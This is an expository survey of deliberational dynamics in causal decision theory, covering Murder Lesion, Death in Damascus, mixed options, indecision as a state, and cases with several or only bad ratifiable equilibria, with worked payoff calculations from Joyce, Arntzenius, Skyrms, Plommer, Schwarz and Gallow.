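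At first she gives herself a 20% chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Egan took causal decision theory to recommend shooting. He thought shooting was clearly irrational, because most people who shoot have the lesion and miss.

Joyce replies that acting on the initial 20% credence in the lesion is like playing blackjack without looking at one's second card. He holds that an agent should act on her expected utilities only when they incorporate all the evidence freely available to her about what her acts would cause. Shooting currently looks better, which is evidence that she will shoot, and so that she has the lesion. She has taken all this evidence into account only when her credence in the lesion is 0.25. Shooting is then worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as not shooting, and Joyce permits either. If her credences in the lesion given each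 act stay fixed, her credence that she will shoot rises from 24% to about 32% as her credence in the lesion rises from 20% to 25%.

Arntzenius reached a similar position in 2008, but for different reasons. He regards unstable decisions as a defect in causal decision theory and, as Armendt reports, repairs it by requiring a rational person to be in deliberative equilibrium. He bases this requirement on the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. Joyce thinks the requirement is unnecessary, because a causal decision theorist who uses all her evidence is already heading for equilibrium.

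Joyce also rejects the maxim about regret. In the equilibrium of Murder Lesion, the agent knows that once she has decided to shoot, she will think she probably has the lesion and will wish she had decided otherwise. But she now thinks there is only a 25% chance that she has the lesion, and so only a 25% chance that this regret would be warranted. If she decides not to shoot, the chance that her regret would be warranted is 75%. Shooting with the lesion means a loss of 30, and not shooting without it means missing out on 10, so the expected losses are equal, at 7.5 each. In Joyce's view, the expected utilities already include everything that matters about future regrets, so counting ratifiability separately would count those regrets twice.

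Proving that an equilibrium exists does not show that deliberation will reach it, and this matters more for some of these accounts than for others. Arntzenius calls the deliberative process a "crutch", a way of seeing that an equilibrium exists. On his view, an ideally rational person is in equilibrium from the start, so Arntzenius needs only Brouwer's theorem, which establishes existence. His theory therefore offers little guidance to someone who is not yet in equilibrium.

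Joyce agrees that perfectly rational agents already have equilibrium beliefs, but he expects everyone else to reason their way to them. He says that the details of the updating rule matter little, provided that it seeks the good and does not abruptly drop an option to zero credence. These conditions do not guarantee that the agent will reach equilibrium. With k = 1, the Nash map meets both of them in Murder Lesion, yet the agent's credence in shooting goes from 0.24 to 0.70, then to 0.09, then to 0.85, and keeps swinging. She has new evidence to consider at every step, so under Joyce's principle she could never act. The rule Joyce uses as an illustration, a version of the Darwin rule, does converge in this case, but slowly: its first step is from 0.24 to only about 0.25. His account therefore needs some restriction on how strongly the agent responds to her current utilities.

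Armendt avoids the difficulty by denying that the agent has to be in equilibrium. On his view, causal decision theory applies at every moment and endorses whichever act currently has the highest expected utility. When Mary, Egan's would-be assassin, thinks that she lacks the lesion, the theory endorses shooting. When she notices her inclination to shoot and comes to think that she probably has the lesion, it endorses refraining. Armendt sees no contradiction, because the endorsements are based on different beliefs. He traces Egan's verdict to stopping the deliberation after one step, when refraining looks better.

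He also points out that deliberation usually has drawbacks. A person may be tired, or the opportunity may pass, and acting on one's current utilities can then be better than carrying on. Joyce's principle covers only free evidence, so it does not apply in these cases. Armendt cites Skyrms's remark that an agent forced to act early should treat her current expected utilities as her best estimates of the final ones.

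If an agent has finitely many options with finite payoffs, one of them has the highest expected utility, so Armendt's version of the theory always gives an answer. But it drops the equilibrium requirement, and the answer can depend on when she is interrupted. The agent with k = 1 who faces the Mean Demon should choose option 2 if she has to act after the first step, and option 1 if she has to act after the second, although she is no better informed about the demon by then. Armendt accepts that cutting deliberation short changes the recommendation, but the arbitrariness is harder to accept for an agent whose deliberation would never settle.

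For ordinary cases, Armendt suggests a shortcut that he thinks Arntzenius and Joyce can also accept. Once an agent recognises that her deliberation is heading for a tie, she can just pick one of the options without working out the exact equilibrium credences, which can be very hard to do when the payoffs and the evidence are uneven. With more than two options, she also has to know which of them would remain candidates at equilibrium.

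### Deliberation that removes the evidence

Most of these calculations assume that an agent's credences in the states given each option stay fixed while she thinks. More recent models drop this assumption. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) starts from an idea that Ellery Eells and Jeffrey developed to defend evidential decision theory. A predictor can forecast what an agent will do because something about her influences both the forecast and the choice. If this influence works only through her beliefs and desires, once she knows those well enough, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. An evidential decision theorist would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as a causal decision theorist does.

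Skyrms had argued that deliberation need not get that far. In his model of an evidential deliberator, her choice becomes weaker evidence about the million as she becomes more certain what she will choose. Suppose she starts undecided. One-boxing has the higher evidential expected value, so she moves towards it, and the difference between her credences in the million given each choice shrinks. The two options tie when the difference reaches 0.001, the threshold Jeffrey pointed out. She stops there, nearly but not fully certain that she will take one box.

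Huttegger asks why she should stop thinking at that point, since her choice is still evidence about the box and she could still learn something from further reflection. In his model, the two conditional credences keep moving towards each other for as long as they differ, however her credences over her options are changing. Once the difference drops below 0.001, two-boxing looks better, and she moves towards certainty that she will take both boxes. Skyrms's state of indecision therefore depends on the assumption that learning stops whenever the options tie. Huttegger limits his conclusion to agents whose deliberation can uncover everything relevant. If the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover by reflection, her choice may always remain evidence about the box.

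Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies the same model to a version of Death in Damascus in which surviving is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. With fixed conditional credences and predictions that are 99% accurate, staying and fleeing have equal causal expected utility when the agent is about 45% confident of fleeing. (Khan gives 47.4%, but at that credence staying is slightly better.) Khan asks whether Huttegger's evidential deliberator would end up in this mixed state too.

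The agent usually does not reach the mixed state. By evidential expected value, staying is worth 10 times her credence that the book lists Aleppo given that she stays. Fleeing is worth 9 minus 10 times her credence that it lists Aleppo given that she flees. The two options are equally good when these conditional credences add up to 0.9. Khan supposes that the conditional credences approach each other at the same rate, so their sum never changes. If the sum is above 0.9, the agent becomes certain that she will stay, and if it is below 0.9, she becomes certain that she will flee. If predictions are right 99% of the time in both cities, the sum is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, so she stays. If the sum is exactly 0.9, she ends with the same credences over her options that she started with. She could reach the mixed state from elsewhere only if the conditional credences approached each other at different rates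 and became equal at just the right moment.

In Newcomb's problem, the final choice is the same however the two processes interact, but in Death in Damascus it depends on details of the agent's psychology for which Khan finds no settled account. The result also fits badly with the story. An agent who faces equally reliable predictions in both cities begins by believing that Death's book is almost always right, yet ends up certain that she will stay and only 50% confident that the book lists Damascus.

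Huttegger noticed the same oddity in a simple version of his Newcomb model, where the agent becomes certain that she will take both boxes but still thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there. He removes it by supposing that her credence that the million is there falls to zero as she becomes certain of two-boxing, and two-boxing is still the better choice. A similar change in Death in Damascus would make her certain that Death is coming to the city where she plans to stay, so fleeing would look better and her choice would be unstable again.

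## What an agent does in an equilibrium of indecision

The man in Damascus reaches equilibrium when he is 50% confident of staying and 50% confident of leaving. These percentages do not determine which city he will be in tomorrow. They might describe a mixed option that he carries out, such as a coin toss. They might describe only his beliefs, so that he can still pick either city. Or they might describe a mental state that will cause him to stay or leave, with a 50% chance of each. Both what he does and whether he has an equilibrium at all depend on which interpretation is right.

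### Carrying out a mixed option

If the equilibrium is a mixed option, the theory outputs a setting for a randomising device. The man sets the device to 50%, it selects a city, and he goes there. The theory therefore determines what he does, apart from chance, as long as he has a device and follows its result.

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, gives two reasons for rejecting this reading. First, people hardly ever have such a device, and there isn't one in the brain. Second, someone who does have one faces a different decision problem, in which every setting of the device is another pure option. Armendt likewise warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options and then solving the new problem.

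Joyce (2009) raises other doubts in his lecture slides, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. He uses a version of Murder Lesion, Egan's example of the would-be assassin, in which hitting the target is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Her initial credence that she has the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4. Suppose she decides to toss a fair coin to settle whether to shoot, and this decision is no evidence about the lesion. The toss is worth 2, so she would do better to shoot outright. Every other mix of shooting and not shooting is also worse than shooting, because its value is between 0 and 4.

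This objection no longer applies once deliberation has brought her credence in the lesion to 0.5. Shooting, not shooting and any mix of the two are then all worth 0. In his later paper, Joyce accepts that the mix matching her equilibrium credences is ratifiable if deciding on it is no evidence about the lesion. But he sees no special merit in it, since all her other options are worth just as much at that point. A practical problem, also mentioned in the slides, is that people can often ignore what the device selects.

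### When the predictor foresees the result

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal depends on a mistake in calculating expected utility. He illustrates the mistake with a bet. An animal shelter will send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and will toss a fair coin to decide whether to send cats or dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. Your friend suggests that you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog.

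Tom and Tim belong to the same species, so you are certain to lose $100. Your friend might argue that a combination of the two bets is worth zero because each bet is worth zero, but averaging their values works only if whatever selects your bet is independent of whether that bet wins.

A mixed option can be a bet of this kind. In one of Plommer's examples, a game-show host has put $100 in one of two boxes, A and B. The contestant may open one box, and she gets an extra $10 if she opens A. The host put the $100 in the box he foresaw she would not open, and she is certain that he foresaw correctly. Skyrms's process of deliberation stops when she is 55% confident that she will open A, because the two boxes are then worth the same:

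- A: 0.45 × $100 + $10 = $55
- B: 0.55 × $100 = $55

Skyrms and Arntzenius value her state at the average of these, which is also $55. But suppose she carries out a mix with these probabilities, and the host has foreseen which box it will lead her to open. She will not get the $100, so she has a 55% chance of $10 and a 45% chance of nothing, and the mix is worth $5.50. Opening either box directly is worth $49.50 more, so she cannot ratify the mix.

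Assuming the host is right, the mix cannot be worth $55. If the mix's result were independent of where the money is, her credence that she will open B and find $100 would be 0.45 × 0.55, or about 25%. But she is certain that the host put the money in the box she will not open.

Plommer proves that changing the probabilities does not help. Take any problem with two pure options, A and B, neither of which is ratifiable. Let M be a mix that selects A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0 and 1. Assume that the agent's credences in the states, given the act she ends up performing, are the same whether she randomised or not. Then:

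U(M | M) = p × U(A | A) + (1 − p) × U(B | B)

U(A | M) = p × U(A | A) + (1 − p) × U(A | B)

Only the last terms differ. Since B is not ratifiable, U(A | B) is higher than U(B | B), so the agent would do better to choose A directly than to use the mix. By the same argument, she would also do better to choose B directly. So no mix is ratifiable.

This result is compatible with Halpern's theorem, because his cost condition rules out predictors who can foresee what a device will select. Plommer agrees that averaging is correct when a predictor foresees only the probabilities, but he thinks Death must foresee more. Otherwise the man could always get a 50% chance of survival by randomising, which would defeat the point of a story about being unable to cheat Death.

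Plommer's assumption holds less clearly in medical cases. In another of Egan's examples, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he does not. In equilibrium, he has a credence of 1/22 that he will press. Averaging gives this state a value of 0, but Plommer calculates that the corresponding mix is worth about −4.3, because if Paul presses the button, he is probably a psychopath.

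One might object that the result of a die roll is no evidence that someone is a psychopath. Plommer replies that if Paul expected to act on a die roll, pressing the button would not be evidence that he is a psychopath either, which contradicts the description of the case. He adds that he is discussing a version in which pressing the button is still evidence. This leaves open whether Paul could use a die if he had one, but using it would change his decision problem, as Arntzenius also noted about randomising devices.

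Plommer makes the same criticism of Joyce's claim that every mix is permissible in equilibrium. In the version of Murder Lesion where missing is worth −30, an agent who uses the equilibrium mix shoots about 32% of the time. If shooting because of the mix is as strong a sign of the lesion as shooting outright, the mix is worth about −5.4, while either pure option is worth 0. Joyce's claim holds only for mixes whose results give no evidence about the lesion.

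### Beliefs and picking

Arntzenius tentatively takes a "mixed decision" to be nothing more than the credences an agent has in her own options when she finishes deliberating. On this reading, the theory's output is a set of credences. In his version of the button example, the agent is called Johnny, and his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 if he presses the button and 0 if he does not. Johnny should end up about 10% confident that he will press it and 9% confident that he is a psychopath. (Arntzenius gives 1/11 and 9/110, but at those credences pressing is slightly better.)

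The theory does not evaluate whether Johnny should press the button, and Arntzenius admits that this is odd. This omission does make the theory less vulnerable to Plommer's objection, because Johnny does not have to carry out a mix. Plommer accepts that a rational agent would finish deliberating with equilibrium credences, but he denies that this lets her avoid regret, and avoiding regret was Arntzenius's reason for introducing mixed decisions.

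Schwarz wants decision theory to connect an agent's beliefs and desires with her behaviour, not just with her beliefs about her behaviour. He considers adding a rule that she acts once she is certain what she will do. This works if deliberation leads her to a ratifiable option. But the man in Damascus ends his deliberation 50% confident that he will go to each city, so the rule never applies to him.

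Joyce connects credences to behaviour differently. The options still in play at equilibrium are equally good, so the agent may choose any of them. She selects one by what he calls picking, a process whose outcome doesn't reflect any reason to prefer that option. The theory gives a set of permitted options, and something outside it determines which one she takes.

If the agent may pick either option, it is unclear what the equilibrium percentages represent. Joyce borrows an answer from Aumann's interpretation of mixed strategies in games. Matching pennies is in equilibrium if each player thinks the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, even if neither tosses a coin. The 50% attached to one player's choice describes the other player's beliefs about it. Joyce acknowledges that the would-be assassin has no opponent, but suggests that her equilibrium credences measure how strongly she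 is motivated towards each act. She might believe that people with her motives shoot 40% of the time without believing that she has a 40% chance of shooting.

These percentages also depend on how she revises her beliefs. In the version of Murder Lesion in Joyce's slides, 70% of people with the lesion shoot, and 10% of people without it do. If she holds fixed her credences in the lesion given each act, her credence that she will shoot ends up at 60%. If she instead holds fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot, it ends up at 40%. Joyce leans towards the second method but says he has no principled argument against the first. An agent who had to carry out a mix would need to know which number to use, but if she may pick either option, the difference does not affect what she may do.

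It is also unclear how someone can act on a pick. If Paul notices his hand moving towards the button, he becomes more confident that he will press it, and therefore that he is a psychopath, which makes not pressing look better. Plommer sees two ways Paul could still press it. He could keep his equilibrium credences until it is too late to stop, which Plommer finds implausible, or he could carry on even though he thinks stopping would be better.

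Joyce holds that a decision Paul can reverse will only lead him back to equilibrium. If his decision is irrevocable, he has to base it on the credences he has before making it. In a later essay, Joyce calls picking "inherently arational", meaning that it does not respond to differences in utility. Paul can therefore pick even though the utilities change as he does so.

In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the book containing that essay, Gallow objects that picking can be a bad way to choose. In his example, an agent must drink from one of two vials. A predictor who is right 60% of the time has poisoned the vial it expected her to choose. She can pay a very small fee to let a coin toss decide for her. The predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land, and if it expected her to use the coin, it tossed its own coin to choose which vial to poison.

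On Joyce's view, she should deliberate until she thinks she is equally likely to choose either vial. Paying for the coin then looks pointless, as it did to the man in Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus, so she should pick a vial herself. But people who pick for themselves get the poisoned vial 60% of the time, compared with 50% for people who use the coin.

Suppose she must first decide whether to use the coin or pick a vial herself later. Joyce agrees that causal decision theory now recommends the coin, because leaving the choice to her later self would give her a 60% chance of drinking poison. Gallow sees no good reason to treat the two cases differently, since in both she picks after she has finished deliberating.

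Joyce can reply that when the agent chooses directly among left, right and the coin, picking is not one of her options. He is right that she has no reason to think one vial is safer than the other. But his theory then allows her to start picking, which it would forbid if picking were an option. The theory leads to an action only through a process that it does not evaluate.

### Indecision as a cause of action

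Schwarz treats indecision as a mental state that causes actions, much as a decision does. From the agent's point of view, which action results is a matter of chance, and the chances match how inclined she is towards each one. A man who is equally inclined towards both cities has a 50% chance of ending up in Aleppo. In a post about the button example, Schwarz describes an approach on which decision theory primarily recommends a state of decision or indecision instead of an act. If that state also causes an act, the theory can account for the agent's behaviour without a device or a separate process of picking.

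In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz called indecision "exactly the right attitude" in cases such as the one with the black and white boxes. On the causal reading, this attitude can be very costly. Suppose the predictor is perfect. When the agent is about 99.9% inclined to open the white box, the two boxes have the same expected utility, about $999, and so does her indecision by Skyrms's average. But if the predictor foresees which box she ends up opening, she will get $1 from the white box or $2 from the black one.

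Schwarz argued in 2021 that some problems therefore have no equilibrium, even if states of indecision count as solutions. Suppose Death always foresees where the man will be, whatever causes him to go there. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Neither city is ratifiable.
2. If he is equally inclined towards both cities, Death foresees where his indecision will take him. He is certain to die, so his indecision is worth −10. Skyrms's average would give −5. (Schwarz's post once prints this as 5.)
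3. The man does not know which city Death is in. If he went straight to Aleppo, he would have a 50% chance of survival, so this option is worth −5. Staying in Damascus is also worth −5.
4. Both cities are therefore better than remaining undecided, so his indecision is not stable.

Uneven indecision is also unstable. Let x be how inclined the man is to go to Aleppo. His indecision is still worth −10, while going to Aleppo is worth −10x and staying is worth −10(1 − x). Both are better than −10 unless x is 0 or 1, in which case he has decided on a city. The man therefore has no ratifiable option and no stable state of indecision.

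This is the same correction that Plommer made to the value of a mixed option, but applied to a mental state. Schwarz's conclusion is compatible with Brouwer's theorem. The Nash map still leaves the man's credences unchanged at 50% each, because both cities are better than his state by the same amount, 5. His state is therefore a fixed point but not an equilibrium. The proof that every fixed point is an equilibrium assumes that indecision has the average value of the options, which contradicts step 2.

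The argument has more force in Schwarz's version where Death is only 60% accurate about decisions but always right about how indecision turns out. The man's possible states then have these values:

| The man's state | Value of that state | Going to Aleppo | Staying in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on Aleppo | −6 | −6 | −4 |
| Decided on Damascus | −6 | −4 | −6 |
| Equally undecided | −10 | −5 | −5 |

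In every row, at least one city is worth more than the man's present state. If his indecision had the average value of −5, it would count as an equilibrium, and the theory would recommend the only state in the table where he is certain to die.

Someone who takes an equilibrium to be only a set of credences can deny that the man resolves his indecision by any process that Death could foresee. Schwarz replies with another example, in which Death predicts the man's choice with 60% accuracy and has a sister who kills anyone who ends up unsure what they will do. Deciding on a city would give the man a 40% chance of survival, but the theory would have him deliberate until he is 50% confident that he will go to each city, and the sister would kill him.

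Arntzenius could rule out a sister who reacts to the slightest doubt. He excludes predictors whose behaviour changes abruptly with small changes in an agent's credences, because he thinks the laws of nature are plausibly continuous. But the sister's chance of striking could rise smoothly with the man's uncertainty. The man would still be in great danger at 50%, and the theory would take no account of it.

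### Whether indecision is an option

Gallow is the Dmitri whose comment on Schwarz's post counted indecision as a third option. The payoffs in his example are:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −10 | 0 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −10 |
| Remain undecided | −10 | −10 |

In the equilibrium Gallow describes, the man gives each city a credence of 1/2. Each city is then worth −5, so the average weighted by his credences is also −5. Remaining undecided is worth −10.

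Gallow objected that the theory both requires indecision as an equilibrium and forbids it as an option. Schwarz replied that the value of indecision must include any harm it causes.

The equilibrium in Gallow's table exists only because the theory assigns the man's credences the average value, −5. If being undecided is worth −10, the theory should not recommend being undecided, and there is no contradiction.

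Gallow has shown that Brouwer's theorem still applies when indecision is one of the options, and that the theory has a problem if it gives the same mental state two different values. Schwarz can avoid this problem by using −10 for both values, but then there is no equilibrium. He has shown that an equilibrium calculated with the average can be a state in which the man is certain to die, even when deciding on a city would give him a chance of survival.

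A defender of the theory might deny that the two states are the same. Perhaps the man with credences of 1/2 is sure that he will decide on a city and just doesn't know which one, whereas remaining undecided means never deciding. This removes the contradiction, but the man still has to settle on a city, and as soon as he does, the other one looks better. Gallow is unhappy with the theory partly because it depends so heavily on whether indecision counts as an option.

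## Problems with several equilibria or with only a bad one

Kakutani's and Brouwer's theorems show that a problem has at least one equilibrium, but not how many it has or whether any of them is good for the agent. A theory that requires her to choose an equilibrium may therefore allow several answers, or a single answer that looks absurd.

### The Nice Demon

Skyrms's Nice Demon has predicted which of two options an agent will choose, and rewards her if she chooses as predicted. She is certain that the prediction is right. Her payoffs are:

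| | Demon predicted option 1 | Demon predicted option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose option 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose option 2 | 0 | 2 |

As in the problem with $10 in one box or $20 in the other, both options are ratifiable.

She can also be in equilibrium while undecided. Let x be her credence that she will choose option 1, which is also her credence that the demon predicted it. Then:

- U(option 1) = x
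- U(option 2) = 2(1 − x)

These are equal when x is 2/3, so she then has no reason to lean either way. Each option is worth only 2/3 there, which makes this the worst of the three equilibria. It is also unstable, because a shift towards either option makes that option look better. If her credence in option 1 rises to 0.7, for example, option 1 is worth 0.7 and option 2 only 0.6, so she leans further towards option 1. With the Mean Demon, a shift towards one option makes the other look better.

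Skyrms has the agent start with a credence of 0.9 that the demon predicted option 1. Option 1 then has an expected payoff of 0.9 and option 2 has one of 0.2, so she settles on option 1 through deliberation and gets 1. If she had started with a credence of 0.5, the expected payoffs would have been 0.5 and 1, and she would have settled on option 2 and got 2.

An evidential decision theorist chooses option 2 wherever she starts, because V stays at 1 for option 1 and 2 for option 2. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists say they end up poorer because the predictor rewards irrationality. They can't give that explanation here, because the demon also pays 2 to causal decision theorists who start below 2/3.

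Problems can have several equilibria even without a predictor. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) notes that an agent may have several ratifiable policies, since the value of an action can depend on what she will do later. Suppose a forgetful person must press one of two buttons on Monday and again on Tuesday, without knowing which day it is. She wins 1 if she presses the first button both times, 2 if she presses the second both times, and nothing if she presses one of each. If her policy is to press the first button, pressing the second on a single day would lose her the prize, so she can ratify this policy even though the other one wins 2.

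### Dependence on starting credences

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) use the name Decision Dependence for the view that what a person ought to do, given her beliefs, sometimes depends on what she believes she will do. This dependence does not by itself make a theory incomplete, because an agent's credences are part of her decision problem. The same theory can give two people different advice about umbrellas if they have different credences in rain. Against the Nice Demon, every rule that seeks the good moves an agent towards option 1 if her initial credence that she will choose it is above 2/3, and towards option 2 if it is below 2/3.

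The more difficult question is whether credences about one's own choice should have this much influence. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, discusses a case he calls Cake in Damascus. A man's fairy godmother has left him a cake, worth 10 to him, in the city where she predicted he would go. The cake is in Damascus with probability 0.9 if he goes there, and in Aleppo with probability 0.6 if he goes there. If a is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, then:

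- U(Aleppo) = 1 + 5a
- U(Damascus) = 9 − 5a

Causal decision theory therefore recommends Aleppo if a is above 4/5 and Damascus if it is below. One defence is that a man who expects to go to Aleppo may have noticed something about himself that his godmother also noticed, in which case his expectation would be evidence about the cake.

Gallow replies that it may be no evidence at all. An evidential decision theorist goes to Damascus whatever he expected at the start, because V is 9 for Damascus and 6 for Aleppo. If he was 85% confident of going to Aleppo, his decision is irrational according to causal decision theory. But once he has decided, his credence in Aleppo falls and the theory requires him to go to Damascus. Gallow argues that the theorist may form an intention to go to Damascus, and that once he has formed it he may act on it, so doing both must have been permissible from the beginning.

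A causal decision theorist can deny that he may form the intention, because forming it will take him to Damascus. He currently values going to Damascus at 4.75 and going to Aleppo at 5.25.

Gallow shows that having everyone start with equal credences in all their options, which might seem natural, makes the advice depend on how someone counts the options. If there is one road to each city, the man starts with a credence of 1/2 in going to Aleppo, and the theory recommends Damascus. If there are five equally good roads to Aleppo and one to Damascus, he starts with a credence of 5/6 in Aleppo. Aleppo is then worth about 5.17 and Damascus 4.83, so the theory recommends Aleppo. The four extra roads make no difference to anything he cares about, yet he now chooses the city where he has a 60% chance of cake over the one where he has a 90% chance.

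This objection applies to a particular way of setting the starting credences. It is weaker against a theory that takes them as given, but such a theory makes no recommendation for agents who lack them. On Levi's and Spohn's view, no one has them while deliberating.

When there are more than two options, the starting credences may not settle the answer either. Rules that seek the good have the same equilibria, as Harper explains, but they can lead to different ones. Suppose a Nice Demon offers three options, worth 1, 4 and 0.1 if the agent chooses as predicted and nothing otherwise. Her starting credences in them are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so the options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.04:

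- Under the Darwin rule, her credences become about 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05 after one step. Option 1 stays ahead, and she ends up with 1.
- Under the Nash map with k = 1, they become about 0.54, 0.15 and 0.31. Option 2 is now worth 0.60 and option 1 only 0.54, so she turns towards option 2 and ends up with 4.

The payoffs and credences are the same in both cases, but the answers differ. A theory that requires her to use some rule that seeks the good, without specifying which, is incomplete here. It fails the test that the same inputs should give the same answer.

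### Picking the best ratifiable option

An agent could instead list her ratifiable options and compare them directly, but ratifiability alone doesn't help her compare them. Skyrms proves that if an option stays ratifiable until the moment of choice, and the agent's credences given each option change continuously, she maximises U by choosing it. This result applies to both options in the Nice Demon problem, so she would endorse either choice after making it.

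*Back to ratificationism?* describes two ways of comparing ratifiable options. Harper's rule uses the agent's present credences, so against the Nice Demon its answer depends on where she starts, just as the result of deliberation does. The alternative is to choose the ratifiable option with the highest value on the supposition that she chooses it, which selects option 2 there wherever she starts.

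Under the alternative rule, an agent can go straight to the best equilibrium, and agents who do this generally end up better off than those who follow Skyrms's process. But Schwarz notes that the agent's change of belief doesn't seem to be based on evidence. If she is 90% confident that she will choose option 1, she can become confident that she will choose option 2 just by deciding on it, without learning anything to suggest that she will.

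The alternative rule also brings back evidential expected value, since the value of an option on the supposition that it is chosen is V. Suppose a perfect predictor gives the agent $1,000,000 if it expected option 1, whatever she goes on to do. She gets another $1 for choosing option 1 if it expected option 1, and another $100 for choosing option 2 if it expected option 2:

| | Predictor expected option 1 | Predictor expected option 2 |
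|---|---|---|
| Choose option 1 | $1,000,001 | $0 |
| Choose option 2 | $1,000,000 | $100 |

Both options are ratifiable. The alternative rule selects option 1, because V is $1,000,001 for option 1 and $100 for option 2. But nearly all of that difference is money her choice cannot affect, and causal decision theorists object to the argument for one-boxing because it counts such money. Harper's rule selects option 2 unless she is more than 99% confident that the predictor expected option 1.

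So Harper's rule respects the causal principle but can leave an agent with the worse payoff against the Nice Demon. The alternative rule gets her the better payoff there but gives up that principle, which many people adopted causal decision theory to keep.

### A ratifiable option worth one cent

Neither rule helps if the only ratifiable option is bad. Skyrms raised this objection in 1984, and *Back to ratificationism?* illustrates it by adding an option to the problem of the black and white boxes. In that problem, the box the agent opens contains $1 or $2 if the predictor is right, while the other contains much more. The added option is to leave both boxes closed and receive one cent. If the predictor expected her to do that, it left both boxes empty.

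Opening either box is still unratifiable. If she supposes she leaves both closed, she expects both to be empty, so one cent is the best she can get. Taking the cent is therefore the only ratifiable pure option, even though opening either box would guarantee her at least a dollar.

Causal decision theory without a ratifiability requirement rarely recommends the cent, because at least one of the boxes looks better unless she is more than 99.99% confident that the predictor expected her to open neither. The requirement causes the problem by ruling out unratifiable options before comparing their value.

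Harper answers the objection using Skyrms's original version, in which the agent chooses one of three shells:

| | Predictor expected shell 1 | Predictor expected shell 2 | Predictor expected shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Choose shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Choose shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure option. But if the agent can randomise, and the predictor foresees only the probabilities she uses, she can also ratify a mix of shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3. Shells 2 and 3 are then each worth about $73.33, and shell 1 is worth nothing. Harper thinks this mix is the intuitively rational choice, and his rule selects it unless the agent is almost certain that the predictor expected shell 1.

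Schwarz's answer in 2014 was similar, except that he counted states of indecision as options. The agent can then ratify being undecided between the black and white boxes, which is worth far more than a cent. He was not fully convinced, because he wondered what she should do if someone severely punished indecision.

Both answers fail if the predictor foresees which box or shell the agent will end up with. Harper's mix would then pay her $10 two times in three and $20 otherwise, an average of $13.33, while choosing shell 2 or shell 3 outright would still be worth $73.33. So she could no longer ratify the mix, even though it would be worth far more than the ten cents under shell 1. Gallow does not require ratifiability, and in a similar three-shell problem his theory ranks the only ratifiable shell last.

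### Dionysos in Damascus

Schwarz returned to the objection in 2021 with a case in which the ratifiable option is terrible. A man can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or go to Homs. The god Dionysos has predicted where the man will end up, whether by choice or through indecision. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be in that city and will draw the man into a somewhat unpleasant orgy if the man is there too. If Dionysos predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. Another god, Alastor, will torture the man if he goes to Homs, whatever Dionysos predicted.

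| | Dionysos predicted Aleppo | Dionysos predicted Damascus | Dionysos predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

This example assumes that Dionysos is always right. If the man supposes that he goes to Homs, he expects gas in the other two cities, so Homs is worth −20 and each of the others −25. Homs is therefore ratifiable. If he supposes that he goes to Aleppo, Damascus looks better by 1, and the reverse holds if he supposes that he stays in Damascus, so neither is ratifiable.

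The man is not in equilibrium when he is equally inclined towards Aleppo and Damascus. Going straight to either city is then worth −0.5 and going to Homs is worth −10, but his indecision is worth −1, because Dionysos foresees where it will take him and he is certain to meet Dionysos there. If indecision had the average value of the options, it would be worth −0.5 too, and this state would be a second, much better equilibrium.

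Schwarz thought Homs was probably the only equilibrium, but there are others by his own definition. Suppose the man is inclined towards Homs with probability 1/11 and towards each of the other cities with probability 5/11. His state is worth (10/11) × (−1) + (1/11) × (−20), or about −2.7. Going straight to Aleppo or Damascus is worth the same, because there is now a 1/11 chance of gas. Going to Homs is worth about −10.9. No option is better than his present state, so that state is an equilibrium.

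This equilibrium is much better than going to Homs, but still hard to accept. The man's indecision is stable only because he has added a risk of torture. He could instead decide on Aleppo and expect nothing worse than the orgy.

Suppose he has to decide on one of the three cities. Schwarz sketches a defence of Homs modelled on the case for two-boxing:

1. A rational choice must be ratifiable, so a rational man goes to Homs.
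2. Dionysos knows that the man is rational, so he predicted Homs and has prepared the gas.
3. Nothing the man does now can change this.
4. He can therefore only choose between torture, at −20, and gas, at −25, so he should go to Homs.

The man may wish Dionysos had thought him irrational, since he would then have had better options. A two-boxer can likewise wish the predictor had expected her to take one box.

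The argument against going to Homs is that the first premise is false. If the man decides on Aleppo, he expects −1, and the only objection is that Damascus would be better by 1. If he decides on Damascus, the only objection is that Aleppo would be better by 1. Since the same objection applies equally to both, it is a poor reason to give up both and accept −20 in Homs. On this view, he may go to Aleppo or Damascus even though he can't ratify either choice.

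Someone who defends choosing Homs rejects the comparison between −1 and −20, because each number applies under a different prediction. Going to Aleppo would not prevent the gas. It would only be good news about what Dionysos had predicted, and a two-boxer already denies that such good news is a reason to choose an option.

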